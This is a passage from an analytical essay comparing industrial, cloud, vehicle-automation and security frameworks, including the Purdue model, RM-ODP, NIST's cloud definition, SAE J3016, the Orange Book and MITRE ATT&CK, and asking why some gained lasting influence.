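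Newer criticism concerns data as well as security. *CRACI (2025)*, a proposal for a cloud-based factory architecture, argues that ISA-95 traps data at separate levels, which makes it hard for analysts to combine. It finds the same hierarchy in RAMI 4.0, a German model intended for modern factories. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues describe companies that coordinate thousands of small solar plants and batteries over the Internet and sell the combined output to the grid. The companies' messages cross several Purdue levels and bypass the grid operator's firewalls.

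Defenders of the model mostly accept these facts. SANS Institute considers it a useful framework even where its layers no longer fit every system. Water Online's *ICS Cybersecurity 101*, a guest column of November 2026, points out that nobody designed it for security, though it gave engineers a natural place to draw boundaries. Zscaler calls the model "deeply relevant" but rejects the security assumptions that developed around it. The company sells cloud security services, so it benefits if factories keep their levels and still connect to the cloud.

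The evidence favours keeping the levels as names for functions and dropping the idea that all traffic moves one level at a time. *Cloud-Fog Automation (2025)*, which sides with the critics, reaches a similar position. It describes ISA-95 as a logical division of functions that no longer determines how engineers physically connect the equipment. The Purdue engineers wrote something close to this before anyone added firewalls to their diagram.

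OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists cloud services, virtual machines and Internet-connected sensors among the reasons the Purdue model's boundaries are hard to enforce. Disconnecting everything is rarely possible, and Carhart explains that wind and solar farms need constant monitoring and adjustment over long distances. A buffer between office and plant still blocks one common route of attack, but it doesn't protect a controller with its own Internet connection. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues treat the Purdue model as a baseline and recommend IEC 62443's method for such cases, because it starts from the risk to each piece of equipment and can cover connections that Purdue's levels miss.

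### Five viewpoints on a distributed system

ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union jointly published the Reference Model of Open Distributed Processing (RM-ODP) in four parts during the 1990s. It covers software whose parts run on several computers, such as a booking system shared by two hospitals. Each of its five viewpoints describes the whole system to answer a different question, so the viewpoints are not layers.

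| Viewpoint | Question | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | What is the system for, and who may do what? | Patients book; doctors approve referrals |
| Information | What data does it hold, and how may the data change? | A doctor cannot have two appointments at once |
| Computational | Which parts does it have, and how do they interact? | The booking part asks the calendar part for free times |
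| Engineering | How do the parts run across several machines? | Each hospital keeps a copy of the calendar |
| Technology | Which products does it use? | A particular database and operating system |

Designers had to write all five descriptions and keep them consistent. Learning the model's own terms also took some effort. ISO/IEC (1998) recommends that readers studying the whole model begin with clause 6 of the overview, read the second and third parts while consulting clauses 7 to 10 of the overview, and then return for clauses 11 and 12.

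Iasa, an association of IT architects, says RM-ODP is logically structured and pays more attention to data than some rival sets of viewpoints. But it reports that few practising architects use the model and advises against it for general work. Two of the viewpoints assume that designers build the system from distributed objects, which are self-contained pieces of software that call one another across a network. The model also has its own notations, which few people understand, and ignores the daily running of a system. Iasa found that it gives little help in turning a description into working software. This is one organisation's judgement and includes no survey, but the few signs of use elsewhere are consistent with it.

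Most of those signs come from standards work and research. ISO/IEC (2009) revised the part that defines the viewpoints, and ISO confirmed that edition in 2019, though it can confirm a standard without knowing whether anyone uses it. ISO/IEC (2015) published a companion standard for drawing the viewpoints in UML, a notation that software designers already knew. The Open Geospatial Consortium, which writes standards for map data, organised its own reference model by viewpoints. Wegmann (2007) and his group at the Swiss university EPFL based a design method on RM-ODP's concepts and used it in projects and courses, though they first had to extend the second part of the standard. None of this shows that firms chose RM-ODP for ordinary software.

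### What the Purdue model offered that RM-ODP did not

A plant engineer could assign each machine already on the floor to a Purdue level without learning a new notation. The levels then helped the plant decide where to put a firewall between the office and the machines, a decision it had to make anyway. From 2010 the engineer could also follow a detailed design from Cisco and Rockwell Automation and buy equipment to match. Each step was useful by itself, so a small plant could install one firewall below level 4 and leave the rest of its network alone. An architect who adopted RM-ODP had to write several descriptions of a system before gaining much from them, and still had to work out how to build it.

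The Purdue levels also aged better than RM-ODP because they sort work that every factory has to do, such as scheduling production and controlling machines, whether signals travel over serial cables, Ethernet or a cloud service. RM-ODP's computational and engineering viewpoints assumed a particular way of building software, and designers who build their systems differently have to adapt both viewpoints before using them.

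## Why did some shared scales and catalogues catch on?

Some of the most widely used technical vocabularies of the past fifteen years are rating scales and catalogues without layers. A two-page definition of cloud computing, a six-level scale of driving automation and a catalogue of computer attacks called ATT&CK all became standard references, and each did better than a respectable rival. They were easy to adopt because people could apply them to products and events that already existed. The Pentagon's Orange Book, which graded the security of computers, was backed by a government order for several years, but manufacturers had to build new products to earn its higher grades, and few customers wanted those products.

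### Two cloud documents from one agency

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) defines the term in about two pages. Cloud computing gives customers on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources that they can obtain and release quickly. A cloud service has five characteristics: customers can order it without dealing with the provider's staff, they can reach it over a network from ordinary devices, the provider shares its equipment among many customers, capacity can grow and shrink quickly, and the provider meters what each customer uses. A company that rents out single servers on yearly contracts would not qualify, even if it advertised them as cloud services.

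The definition also names four deployment models (private, community, public and hybrid), which describe who shares the equipment. Its three service models describe how much of the system the customer controls.

| Part of the system | Infrastructure as a service | Platform as a service | Software as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical servers | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
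| Application | Customer | Customer | Provider, apart from some settings |

The service models help settle practical questions, such as who has to patch a security flaw in an operating system. An infrastructure customer has to install the patch, but a platform customer can leave it to the provider.

NIST published its definition of cloud computing as Special Publication 800-145 in September 2011, but it had been circulating for years. NIST counted 15 drafts before the final version, and the fifteenth, by Mell and Grance (2009), is dated 7 October 2009. The definition's opening words gained only one adjective, "ubiquitous", in the next two years.

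In the same month NIST also published a reference model for the cloud. *NIST Cloud Computing Reference Architecture* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2011) describes five actors in 35 pages. The consumer buys a service from the provider, the carrier transports data between them, the broker helps consumers choose and combine services, and the auditor checks performance and security. Engineers from companies, universities and standards bodies had commented on the model for about six months. Liu and colleagues intended it to help federal agencies compare offers and find where standards were missing. They called it a "logical extension" of the definition, which they already described as widely accepted.

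Researchers cite the definition far more often than the reference architecture. *Peter M. Mell*, a profile on the ranking site AcademicInfluence.com, lists 13,984 citations for the definition and another 1,170 under a duplicate entry. A separate index of research papers lists 221 for the reference architecture. The two sites probably count differently, but that doesn't explain a gap of more than sixty to one. The figures still exaggerate the definition's influence, because papers on the cloud need to define the term at the start and can cite this definition without using it again.

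The law is better evidence that the definition caught on. A section of the US Code gives "cloud computing" the meaning in Special Publication 800-145 "or any successor document", so NIST can change the legal meaning by revising its own definition. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, repeats this wording on its website. The clearest sign that anyone used the reference architecture is a later document, also from NIST, that adds a security model to it.

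NIST's definition of cloud computing was easier to adopt than its reference architecture. A lawyer drafting a contract can take one term from the definition, such as "infrastructure as a service", and ignore the rest. NIST also claimed no copyright in it. The reference architecture is useful mainly to someone willing to describe a whole arrangement in its terms. Most customers already know who their provider is and gain little from classifying their telephone company as a "cloud carrier".

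There is little sign that either document changed what companies sold. Amazon had been renting out storage and servers since 2006, and Mell and Grance said they did not intend to prescribe any method of delivering a service. Their definition named products that already existed, and the government later used it as a test for them.

### Levels of driving automation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, published a scale for driving automation, from 0 to 4, in a policy statement of May 2013. SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, issued its standard J3016, with levels from 0 to 5, in January 2014, and this later scale was the one that caught on. The table shows roughly how the two correspond.

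| SAE level | Who does the driving | NHTSA level, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human driver | 0 |
| 1 | The human, with help on steering or speed | 1 |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed while the human watches the road | 2 |
| 3 | The system, in some conditions, but the human must take over when asked | 3 |
| 4 | The system, in some conditions, with no human needed as backup | 4 |
| 5 | The system, wherever a human could drive | 4 |

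The SAE and NHTSA scales differ most at the top. SAE places a driverless taxi that works only in one city at level 4 and a car that could drive itself anywhere at level 5, but NHTSA's scale did not separate them. The distinction matters commercially because a company can build the taxi without solving the much harder problem of driving everywhere.

For more than two years, "level 4" could therefore mean different things. In January 2016, NHTSA's *Autonomous Vehicles Policy Update 2016* still used the agency's own scale and promised guidance on fully autonomous vehicles within six months. The resulting policy, which the Center for Automotive Research's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Overview and Comments* dates to 19 September 2016, adopted SAE's definitions. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOT Releases Policy for Driverless Vehicle Testing and Deployment on US Roads*, a law firm's summary, describes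 the result as a single federal definition.

Under the policy, manufacturers had to determine the level of each system themselves, and NHTSA would review their answers and tell them if it disagreed. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reports that some people in the industry and the press had mistaken NHTSA's 2013 scale for a competing or joint standard. The article presents NHTSA's switch to J3016 as proof that J3016 had become the global reference. Mobility Engineering is part of SAE's media business, but the switch does support the article's main point.

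NHTSA could change scales easily because it had to edit only its own documents, whereas a company that left TCP/IP for OSI had to replace software and retrain staff. SAE also kept its scale up to date. Its record for SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) shows a revision on 30 September 2016, less than two weeks after the federal policy. In 2018, SAE and ISO formed a joint group, which produced SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

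Regulators have since attached duties to the levels. California requires a permit to test vehicles at levels 3 to 5 on public roads, and in 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes of cars with level 2 systems or higher. These rules give companies a reason to classify their systems at a low level. In letters to California's regulators in 2020 and 2021, Tesla classed the feature it sold as "Full Self-Driving" at level 2, so it needed no testing permit. Tesla therefore had a reason to stress the human driver's role to regulators and the car's abilities to customers.

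### Do the levels mislead drivers?

Critics argue that J3016's level numbers look like a safety ranking, with each level safer than the one below. The levels describe only how a manufacturer intends the system and the human to share the driving, not how well the system drives. SAE also leaves crash avoidance features out of the classification, so a car that brakes by itself to avoid a collision can still be at level 0.

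Safety researchers worry most about levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the car may steer and keep its distance for an hour without help, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the driver may look away but must be ready to take over when the system asks. The two can feel similar from the driver's seat until the car meets something it cannot handle. A driver who remembers only that the car is "level 2 of 5" doesn't know whether they must watch the road.

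The best-known evidence of confusion concerns product names. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers and published the results in 2019. About 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot". For each of the four other names in the survey, a third or fewer thought so. The respondents were reacting to brand names, which J3016 does not govern. The survey is therefore a strong argument against the name "Autopilot" but only a weak one against the SAE levels, which many buyers never see.

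The levels can still be blamed for confusion among professionals. The 2021 revision added corrections and clarifications to address "frequently misunderstood concepts", and most readers of a technical standard are engineers, lawyers and officials. SAE wrote the levels so that those readers could describe a design. The levels do that fairly well, but they make poor instructions for drivers.

The American government did not rely on drivers to understand the levels. On the day the 2016 policy came out, the Department of Transportation also announced guidance on recalls of partly automated cars. Under that guidance, the agency could treat a system as an unreasonable risk to safety if it failed to allow for a distracted driver who might not retake control in time. This makes carmakers responsible for dealing with distraction, and they can install a camera that checks whether the driver is looking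 at the road.

### The Orange Book's seven classes

Computer security had an official rating scale thirty years before cars did. The scale grew out of a problem the American armed forces met around 1970, when several people began to use one computer at the same time. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the Air Force's transport command wanted to let people without security clearance use a computer that also held data on secret missions. Experts warned that nobody knew how to build such a system safely. The government paid contractors to develop special operating systems, with little success. In the late 1970s, the Pentagon decided to set criteria for the products ordinary computer companies sold.

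The Pentagon published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover, in August 1983. Grace Nibaldi of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, had written a first proposal for it in 1979. A new centre at the National Security Agency examined products and assigned each one a class. Each class included the requirements of those below it, as laboratory biosafety levels do.

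The table lists the classes from least to most secure. The examples come from a public draft and a speech from 1982, and the last column totals Lipner's yearly figures, which include some products more than once.

| Class | Name | Example given in 1982 | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Any product without an evaluation | none |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Unix | 1 |
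| C2 | Controlled access protection | IBM's mainframe system with an added security product | 32 |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | A Honeywell system modified for the military | 28 |
| B2 | Structured protection | Multics, as modified for the Pentagon | 6 |
| B3 | Security domains | A version of Multics that Honeywell never finished | 5 |
| A1 | Verified design | Experimental systems such as Honeywell's SCOMP | 4 |

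In the C classes, users decide who may read their files. From B1 upwards, the system itself enforces the rules, using labels that mark how secret each file is. Suppose an officer cleared for Top Secret runs a program that tries to copy a Top Secret report into a file open to people with a lower clearance. A C2 system allows the copy if the officer has permission to write to the file, but a B1 system refuses even if the officer wants the copy made.

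The centre expected companies to pass at C2 quickly, move on to B1, and then do the important work at B2 and above. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". By 1990, though, Multics and SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems rated B2 or higher.

### Why buyers and vendors left it

Trouble with vendors started at the first evaluations. IBM's security product RACF was listed in 1982 as an example of a C2 product, but it received only C1 in 1984. According to discussions at the time, RACF did not guarantee that a new file would be free of data from deleted ones, and IBM's engineers thought that checking for this would slow the machine too much.

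Later disputes were about what the text meant. For example, the class C2 requirements covered access to "named objects", and vendors and evaluators disagreed over whether these included the channels that programs use to exchange messages. The first public draft, of May 1982, had given real systems as examples, but the later drafts and the published book left them out, so evaluators had to interpret the wording without them. Evaluators and vendors argued in an online forum, where one 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The forum collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000.

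By the mid-1980s evaluators also wanted detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the book required little at those classes. Companies hired people to write documents that their developers did not use. The centre meanwhile issued companion guides with covers in other colours. The NIST (1985) entry for the revised edition of December 1985 lists several of them, including a questionnaire for product evaluations.

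A bigger problem was that hardly any buyers wanted the higher classes. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 for lack of a market. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system for personal computers and then gave it to a security consultancy. The centre had assumed that banks and other companies would want mandatory controls too, but by 1990 it was clear they did not.

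The controls were also awkward to use. The Naval Research Laboratory tried them in a military email system and found it almost unusable, because its users constantly needed to move information between levels of secrecy. Designers could exempt trusted programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the mathematical argument that the system was secure. MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997) describes another problem, covert channels, which designers could not eliminate in practice. For instance, a program that holds secret data might slow the machine down and speed it up in a pattern that another program can read.

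Computers were also changing. Schaefer, who contributed to the book, notes in the retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that its seven classes were explicitly for standalone computers. Within a few years of the book's publication, offices were connecting their computers into networks.

### The order to reach C2 by 1992

Few products existed at the higher classes, so the government turned to a lower one. *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), issued that July by NTISSC, a federal committee on information security, gave agencies and their contractors five years to provide C2 protection on computers whose users did not all have permission to see everything on them. Donald Latham, the committee's chairman, signed it while he was also planning the military's move to OSI as a Pentagon official. The Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated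 Information Systems* (1988) repeated the 1992 deadline for the armed forces. People called the campaign "C2 by '92".

Both documents allowed exceptions, on grounds much like those for waivers from GOSIP, the order to buy OSI products. An agency could get an exception if the change would cost too much, be technically unsound or interfere with its work, provided a senior official put the reasons in writing. The military's directive also exempted personal computers that could not support the controls.

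Unlike GOSIP, the C2 order seems to have worked. Lipner's table lists 24 evaluations from 1984 to 1991 and 52 from 1992 to 1998. The busiest year was 1994, with 17, which means many products arrived after the deadline. Most big vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, and soon federal buyers could hardly find an operating system without the rating. Agencies complied by buying what they would have bought anyway, whereas under GOSIP they were supposed to buy an extra set of protocols they had little use for.

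C2 also required far less than the higher classes. The 1987 policy lists a separate login for each user, a record of security-related events, control over who can read what, and clearing leftover data before someone else can see it. These features are now common. Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added them without the Orange Book, and whether the evaluators' particular interpretations were worth the cost.

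### What replaced it

The centre accepted only American vendors, so other countries set up their own schemes. Many of them agreed on a set of criteria called ITSEC, so a company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. Negotiations on a single international scheme, the Common Criteria, began in the early 1990s, and it replaced both the Orange Book and ITSEC at the end of the decade. By Lipner's count, 17 countries were carrying out evaluations under it in the mid-2010s and nine more accepted the results.

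The Orange Book's classes combined a product's security features with the thoroughness of the checks on them. The Common Criteria separated the two, so a firewall could earn a rating without the file labels that a military mainframe needed. Early evaluations still required long design documents, however. In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial software, and it became clear that rated products resisted attack no better than others.

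The members of the scheme eventually concluded that the detailed examinations brought no benefit and moved to short lists of features with specific tests. In 2014 the American part of the scheme stated that broad evaluations of operating systems, which had been the main purpose of the Orange Book, did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good. He credits it with making vendors pay attention to security and eventually leading to international cooperation, but thinks it drew researchers into unproductive work. He reviewed the book before publication and later helped to build a different approach, running Microsoft's programme for writing secure software. The evaluation figures support his view of the higher classes. His doubts about C2 are harder to check because we cannot know how the computer industry of the 1990s would have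 developed without the order.

### From the Kill Chain to ATT&CK

The Orange Book classified products by their defences. Security teams later wanted a way to describe what attackers do. In 2011 Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin published the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an attack into seven steps:

1. Reconnaissance, in which the attacker studies the target.
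2. Weaponization, which prepares a harmful file.
3. Delivery, for example by email.
4. Exploitation of a weakness, so that the attacker's code runs.
5. Installation of software that lets the attacker return.
6. Command and control, a channel for sending orders to the infected machine.
7. Actions on objectives, such as stealing files.

In the Cyber Kill Chain, an attacker has to complete seven steps, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attack. Managers could understand this at once, and the model encouraged companies to look for intruders earlier. But the first six steps only lead up to the attacker's control of a first machine. Everything afterwards, which may go on for months, falls into step 7. The model also fits poorly when an attacker logs in with a stolen password and never installs anything.

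In 2013 MITRE's researchers began a list of methods that real intruders had used inside Windows networks, so that one team could imitate those intruders while another practised detecting them. MITRE published the list in May 2015 as ATT&CK, with 96 techniques under nine tactics. A tactic is the attacker's purpose, such as obtaining passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Each technique has a number.

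The table follows one ordinary intrusion through both schemes.

| What the attacker does | Kill Chain step | ATT&CK tactic | ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails an infected attachment | Delivery | Initial access | T1566.001, Spearphishing Attachment |
| Sets a program to restart every day | Installation | Persistence | T1053.005, Scheduled Task |
| Copies passwords from a computer's memory | Actions on objectives | Credential access | T1003.001, LSASS Memory |
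| Uses them to log in to a second computer | Actions on objectives | Lateral movement | T1021.001, Remote Desktop Protocol |
| Sends files out over the control channel | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration | T1041, Exfiltration Over C2 Channel |

The last three rows require different defences, but the Kill Chain calls them all "Actions on objectives", which is too broad to write a rule for. A security analyst can act on T1003.001, for example by writing a rule that raises an alarm when an unexpected program reads the part of Windows' memory that holds passwords.

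### How ATT&CK got into security products

MITRE built its ATT&CK catalogue from published reports of attacks. Each technique's page names the groups and malicious programs that have used it, cites the reports, and gives advice on prevention and detection. Sceptical engineers could therefore check that a technique was real, which made it easier to justify spending time on it. MITRE accepts contributions from outsiders and normally publishes new versions twice a year, so a technique attackers have only recently adopted can soon have its own numbered entry.

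MITRE's licence also permits commercial use without payment, and MITRE publishes the whole catalogue on its website and as data that software can load. Software companies could put the technique numbers in their products without negotiating, and update them by downloading a new file. Lockheed Martin's Kill Chain was free to read too, but its seven steps contained little data for software to load.

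By October 2025, ATT&CK's main catalogue, which covers office and cloud systems, had 14 tactics, more than 200 techniques and more than 450 sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of techniques. MITRE maintains separate catalogues for mobile phones and industrial control systems, and later made ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI.

People who don't know each other use ATT&CK's vocabulary without being prompted, which shows that it has taken hold. Microsoft, Splunk and Elastic label alerts or detection rules with ATT&CK techniques, and so does Sigma, a free format for sharing detection rules that work with many products. The US government's cybersecurity agency lists the technique numbers in its public warnings, so a company that reads one can search its own rules for the same numbers.

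Vendors also use the numbers in their marketing. Since 2018 MITRE has tested security products against imitations of known attackers, and vendors advertise how many of the steps their products detected. These totals can overstate what a product detects, because an attacker can carry out one technique in many ways and a rule may catch only one of them. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne took part for years but skipped the 2025 round.

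ATT&CK also has gaps because it relies on published reports. Companies do not report every intrusion, and researchers can write only about those that somebody noticed, so the catalogue probably covers detected attackers best.

Security staff still use the Kill Chain's seven steps to explain an attack to people who don't need technique numbers. The steps present an attack as a sequence of events, which ATT&CK's tactics don't, since an attacker may skip some and return to others. MITRE describes the two models as complementary.

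## What separates the frameworks that lasted from those that did not?

Nearly every framework that lasted benefited its first user before anyone else adopted it. No other likely cause fits the cases as well, though several others matter for one kind of influence. Specifications got into products when they were developed alongside working software, while some terms spread from documents that were expensive, out of date or not backed by any rule.

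The table compares the cases on seven possible causes. In the second column, "terms" means people use the framework's vocabulary, "products" means it changed what companies build or install, and "rules" means governments wrote it into requirements. A question mark means there is too little evidence to judge.

| Case | Influence | Followed working practice | Free to read and use | Useful to first adopter | Updates | Enforcement | Teaching and exams | Definitions |
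|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP | Products | Grew with it | Mostly | Partly | Yes | On research networks | Yes | Strict |
| OSI protocols | Rules, until 1995 | No | No | No | Slow | Weak | Yes | Strict, many options |
| OSI model | Terms | Lower layers only | Not at first | Yes | Last in 1994 | No | Yes | Loose |
| Three database levels | Terms, mostly in teaching | Partly | ? | Yes | No | No | Yes | Loose |
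| Purdue model | Terms, products | Mostly | ? | Yes | By other committees | No | Some | Loose |
| RM-ODP | Little | ? | ? | No | Yes | No | A little | Strict |
| NIST cloud definition | Terms, rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | None since 2011 | Later, in US law | ? | Strict |
| NIST cloud reference architecture | Little | Yes | Yes | No | Little | No | ? | Loose |
| SAE driving levels | Terms, rules | Partly | ? | Yes | Yes | Later | ? | Strict |
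| NHTSA's 2013 driving levels | Brief | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | ? | Strict |
| Orange Book, class C2 | Products and rules, until the late 1990s | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Extra guides | Yes | ? | Disputed |
| Orange Book, classes B2 to A1 | Little | No | Yes | Few wanted it | Extra guides | No | ? | Disputed |
| Cyber Kill Chain | Terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | ? | Loose |
| ATT&CK | Terms, products | Yes | Yes | Yes | Twice a year | No | ? | Strict |

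For each cause, the next table lists frameworks that had it but did not gain lasting influence (second column) and frameworks that gained lasting influence without it (third column).

| Cause | Had it, but left little or faded | Lacked it, but lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Followed working practice | Cloud reference architecture | Level 5 of the SAE scale |
| Free to read and use | Cloud reference architecture | OSI layer names |
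| Useful to first adopter | NHTSA's 2013 levels | TCP/IP, in part |
| Updates | RM-ODP | Three database levels, Kill Chain |
| Enforcement | Orange Book, class C2 | ATT&CK |
| Teaching and exams | OSI layers 5 and 6 | IS-IS |
| Loose definitions | Cloud reference architecture | ATT&CK |

For each cause, some frameworks lasted without it and others had it but did not last, so none of the causes is necessary or sufficient. Some of these exceptions are much stronger than others.

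### Usefulness to the first adopter

Thaler and Aboba, two members of the Internet Architecture Board, ran a similar test on eight networking case studies in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (2008). They concluded that a protocol's early success depends mainly on meeting a real need and on being "incrementally deployable", meaning that early adopters benefit even if the rest of the Internet doesn't support it. Their clearest example is network address translation, which lets several computers share one Internet address. A household can install it without asking its service provider or anyone else.

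Multicast, which sends a single copy of a stream, such as video, towards many receivers, did badly between separate networks. The code and specification were open and free of restrictions, but every router between the sender and a receiver had to support multicast. Network operators would have had to pay for the router changes, while application makers would have received most of the benefit. Thaler and Aboba think a protocol succeeds most easily when the people who have to install it also benefit from it.

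Several frameworks outside networking also lasted or failed depending on whether the organizations that did the work of adopting them got the benefit. A factory that puts a firewall below level 4 of the Purdue model pays for it and gets the protection. A security team that labels its alerts with ATT&CK numbers can search them the same day. For the higher classes of the Orange Book, computer makers paid for years of design documents and evaluation, but the Pentagon was the main customer that wanted the result.

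Thaler and Aboba rate none of the network protocols of TCP/IP's day as incrementally deployable, and say TCP/IP succeeded anyway because there were few enough machines for everyone to change on one day. DARPA owned the network and could set the date, so an order from a body with that authority can apparently replace early benefits. But Thaler and Aboba's rating seems too harsh by their own definition, because a company that bought TCP/IP to connect its own computers benefited whatever outsiders used. OSI could have offered companies the same benefit if the products had been ready.

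NHTSA's 2013 scale was useful by itself, but it disappeared because SAE's scale did the same job and drew a finer distinction at the top. A useful framework can be replaced by a close substitute if switching requires only some editing.

### Products needed working practice first

The best evidence that practice has to come first comes from comparing parts of the same framework, since they shared a publisher, price and publicity. In his 1980 survey, Zimmermann found existing standards or proposals for OSI's first four layers and none for layer 5. Engineers now use the layer numbers 2, 3 and 4 every day and almost never use 5. He wrote before anyone knew which numbers engineers would use, so hindsight could not have influenced the survey. The Orange Book shows the same pattern. Vendors could reach class C2 by adding controls to systems they already sold, but A1 required specially designed products,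 and few companies built any.

Hanseth, Monteiro and Hatling (1996), in *Developing Information Infrastructure*, trace the difference between OSI and the Internet to the order of work. ISO's committees agreed on a specification and left manufacturers to turn it into software, which users would then adopt. An Internet protocol started as a proposed standard, became a draft standard only after engineers had built and evaluated at least two independent versions, and then became a full standard. Engineers were therefore using and correcting protocols long before the standards were final. In January 1995, only 51 of the 201 Internet standards had completed all three stages.

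Terms can spread before the thing they describe exists if people need to talk about it. When SAE defined level 5, no company sold a car that could drive itself everywhere, but engineers and officials needed a name for what existing systems could not do. OSI's session layer was also named before it was much used, but few people ever needed to talk about it.

### Price, updates and teaching

Thaler and Aboba found that free code and open specifications matter most when rival protocols offer similar benefits. Novell's IPX was arguably better designed than the Internet Protocol at first, but Novell kept its code and specification closed, while anyone could copy the Berkeley version of TCP/IP. In most of the cases Thaler and Aboba studied, good design had little effect on early success. This counts against the view that TCP/IP won on quality, and it fits Maathuis and Smit's finding that the TCP/IP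 and OSI protocol families were close in their core functions.

A proprietary technology can still spread if there is no alternative. WEP, the encryption scheme in early Wi-Fi equipment, relied on a proprietary cipher and used it badly. It became common anyway because networks had no other option and each could turn it on without waiting for others.

Openness matters much less when people adopt only a framework's terms than when they copy its contents. ISO charged for the OSI standard for many years, but people learned the layer names from textbooks and colleagues and had no reason to buy it. ATT&CK's free licence mattered because companies copied the catalogue itself into their products.

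Updates matter more when a framework's subject changes quickly. ATT&CK would soon lose its value if MITRE stopped adding new methods of attack. Layer names, by contrast, are more useful if they stay the same, because an engineer can read a fault report from 1995 and know what "layer 2" means. When the Purdue model needed a change, its users added level 3.5 themselves. RM-ODP's committee revised the standard in 2009, but architects who had found the first version too laborious had little reason to look at the next.

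Teaching kept OSI's terms familiar, but not all of them are useful. Network technicians still memorise layers 5 and 6, while large Internet providers run IS-IS, which beginners' exams hardly mention. Some teachers stopped believing in the material. *Why the OSI Seven-Layer Model Must Die* (Tilkov, 2004) quotes David Chappell, who had given seminars on OSI for several years and by then wanted help to "kill this seven-layered beast".

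Chappell's campaign has had little effect on working engineers. Bowker and Star (1999) offer an explanation in *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classifications such as the international list of diseases. People learn a profession's categories by handling its tools and talking to its members. With practice the categories come to seem natural, and members forget that anyone chose them. An engineer who says "layer 3" is thinking about a router, not about a committee in 1978. Exams can introduce people to a category, but daily work makes it a habit, and layers 5 and 6 never became part of daily work.

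### What enforcement can do

*How things (actor-net)work* (Bowker and Star, 1996) argues that a standard will probably fail if nobody can enforce it. Its example is an announcement that all diplomats must speak Esperanto from tomorrow. By 1999, Bowker and Star had added a second way for a standard to succeed, a "grassroots movement". ATT&CK and the Kill Chain support this addition, since security staff adopted both without being ordered to.

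Orders to adopt a framework worked for TCP/IP and class C2, which had suitable products within reach, but failed for the OSI protocols, which did not. Once the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book, vendors had no reason to seek a C2 rating, although many of the controls C2 required are now ordinary features. The cloud definition and the SAE levels have a better chance of outlasting the rules that cite them, because people were already using both when the rules appeared. Both are also precise enough for a rule to cite, unlike the OSI model.

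### Loose terms and strict methods

Looseness seems to help the OSI model but hurt the cloud reference architecture, while strictness seems to help ATT&CK but hurt RM-ODP. Star and Griesemer (1989) offer an explanation in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, a study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. The museum relied on biologists, amateur collectors, trappers, farmers and university officials. Star and Griesemer found that these groups could work together despite their different aims because they shared boundary objects, which are loose enough for each group to adapt to its own needs but keep enough of their form for all of them to recognise.

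One kind of shared reference is a diagram or general category that is "fairly vague" and therefore easy to adapt. Another has a fixed outline that each group fills in differently. For example, collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, and biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the same state border. OSI's layers resemble the first kind. The Purdue levels resemble the second, since the model's designers filled them with tasks and network engineers later filled them with equipment.

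The museum needed strict methods as well as vague objects. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, required collectors to record the habitat and time of each capture in a standard notebook and to preserve specimens in a fixed way. The rules were strict but simple, and they covered only how to do the work. An amateur could follow them without knowing any evolutionary theory, and the biologists could then use the results. ATT&CK works more like Grinnell's notebooks, because an analyst can give an event the right number without accepting any theory of how attacks unfold. RM-ODP was strict too, but designers had to learn a whole way of thinking before they could fill in anything.

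Star later complained that readers had reduced the idea to vagueness. She had meant that groups move back and forth between a loose version they all share and a precise version each uses in its own work. Engineers do this when they speak of a "layer 3 problem" in a meeting and then look up an exact route in a router's settings.

In a passage Moore quotes, she warns that administrators and regulators tend to "standardize and make equivalent" the loose and the precise versions. The Orange Book's evaluators ran into this problem in disputes with vendors over "named objects". SAE's levels have held up better under regulation, probably because SAE wrote precise definitions before regulators attached duties to them.

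Star and Griesemer also say that no single person or group designed the museum's boundary objects, which came out of the work itself. That fits level 3.5 and the shorthand use of layer numbers, but not the cloud definition, whose drafters set out to write a shared definition and succeeded.

### Does flexibility explain the results?

Hanseth and colleagues think that a large network survives only if its engineers can keep changing it, and that standards can help them do so. If engineers fix the boundary between two parts, they can replace either part. On this count, they call the OSI model "an excellent example" of good division into layers, but they criticise its protocols, which had so many features that companies could hardly build them, let alone change them. In OSI's mail standard, for instance, a person's address could include the organisation's mail provider. If it did, a firm that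 changed provider had to change every employee's address.

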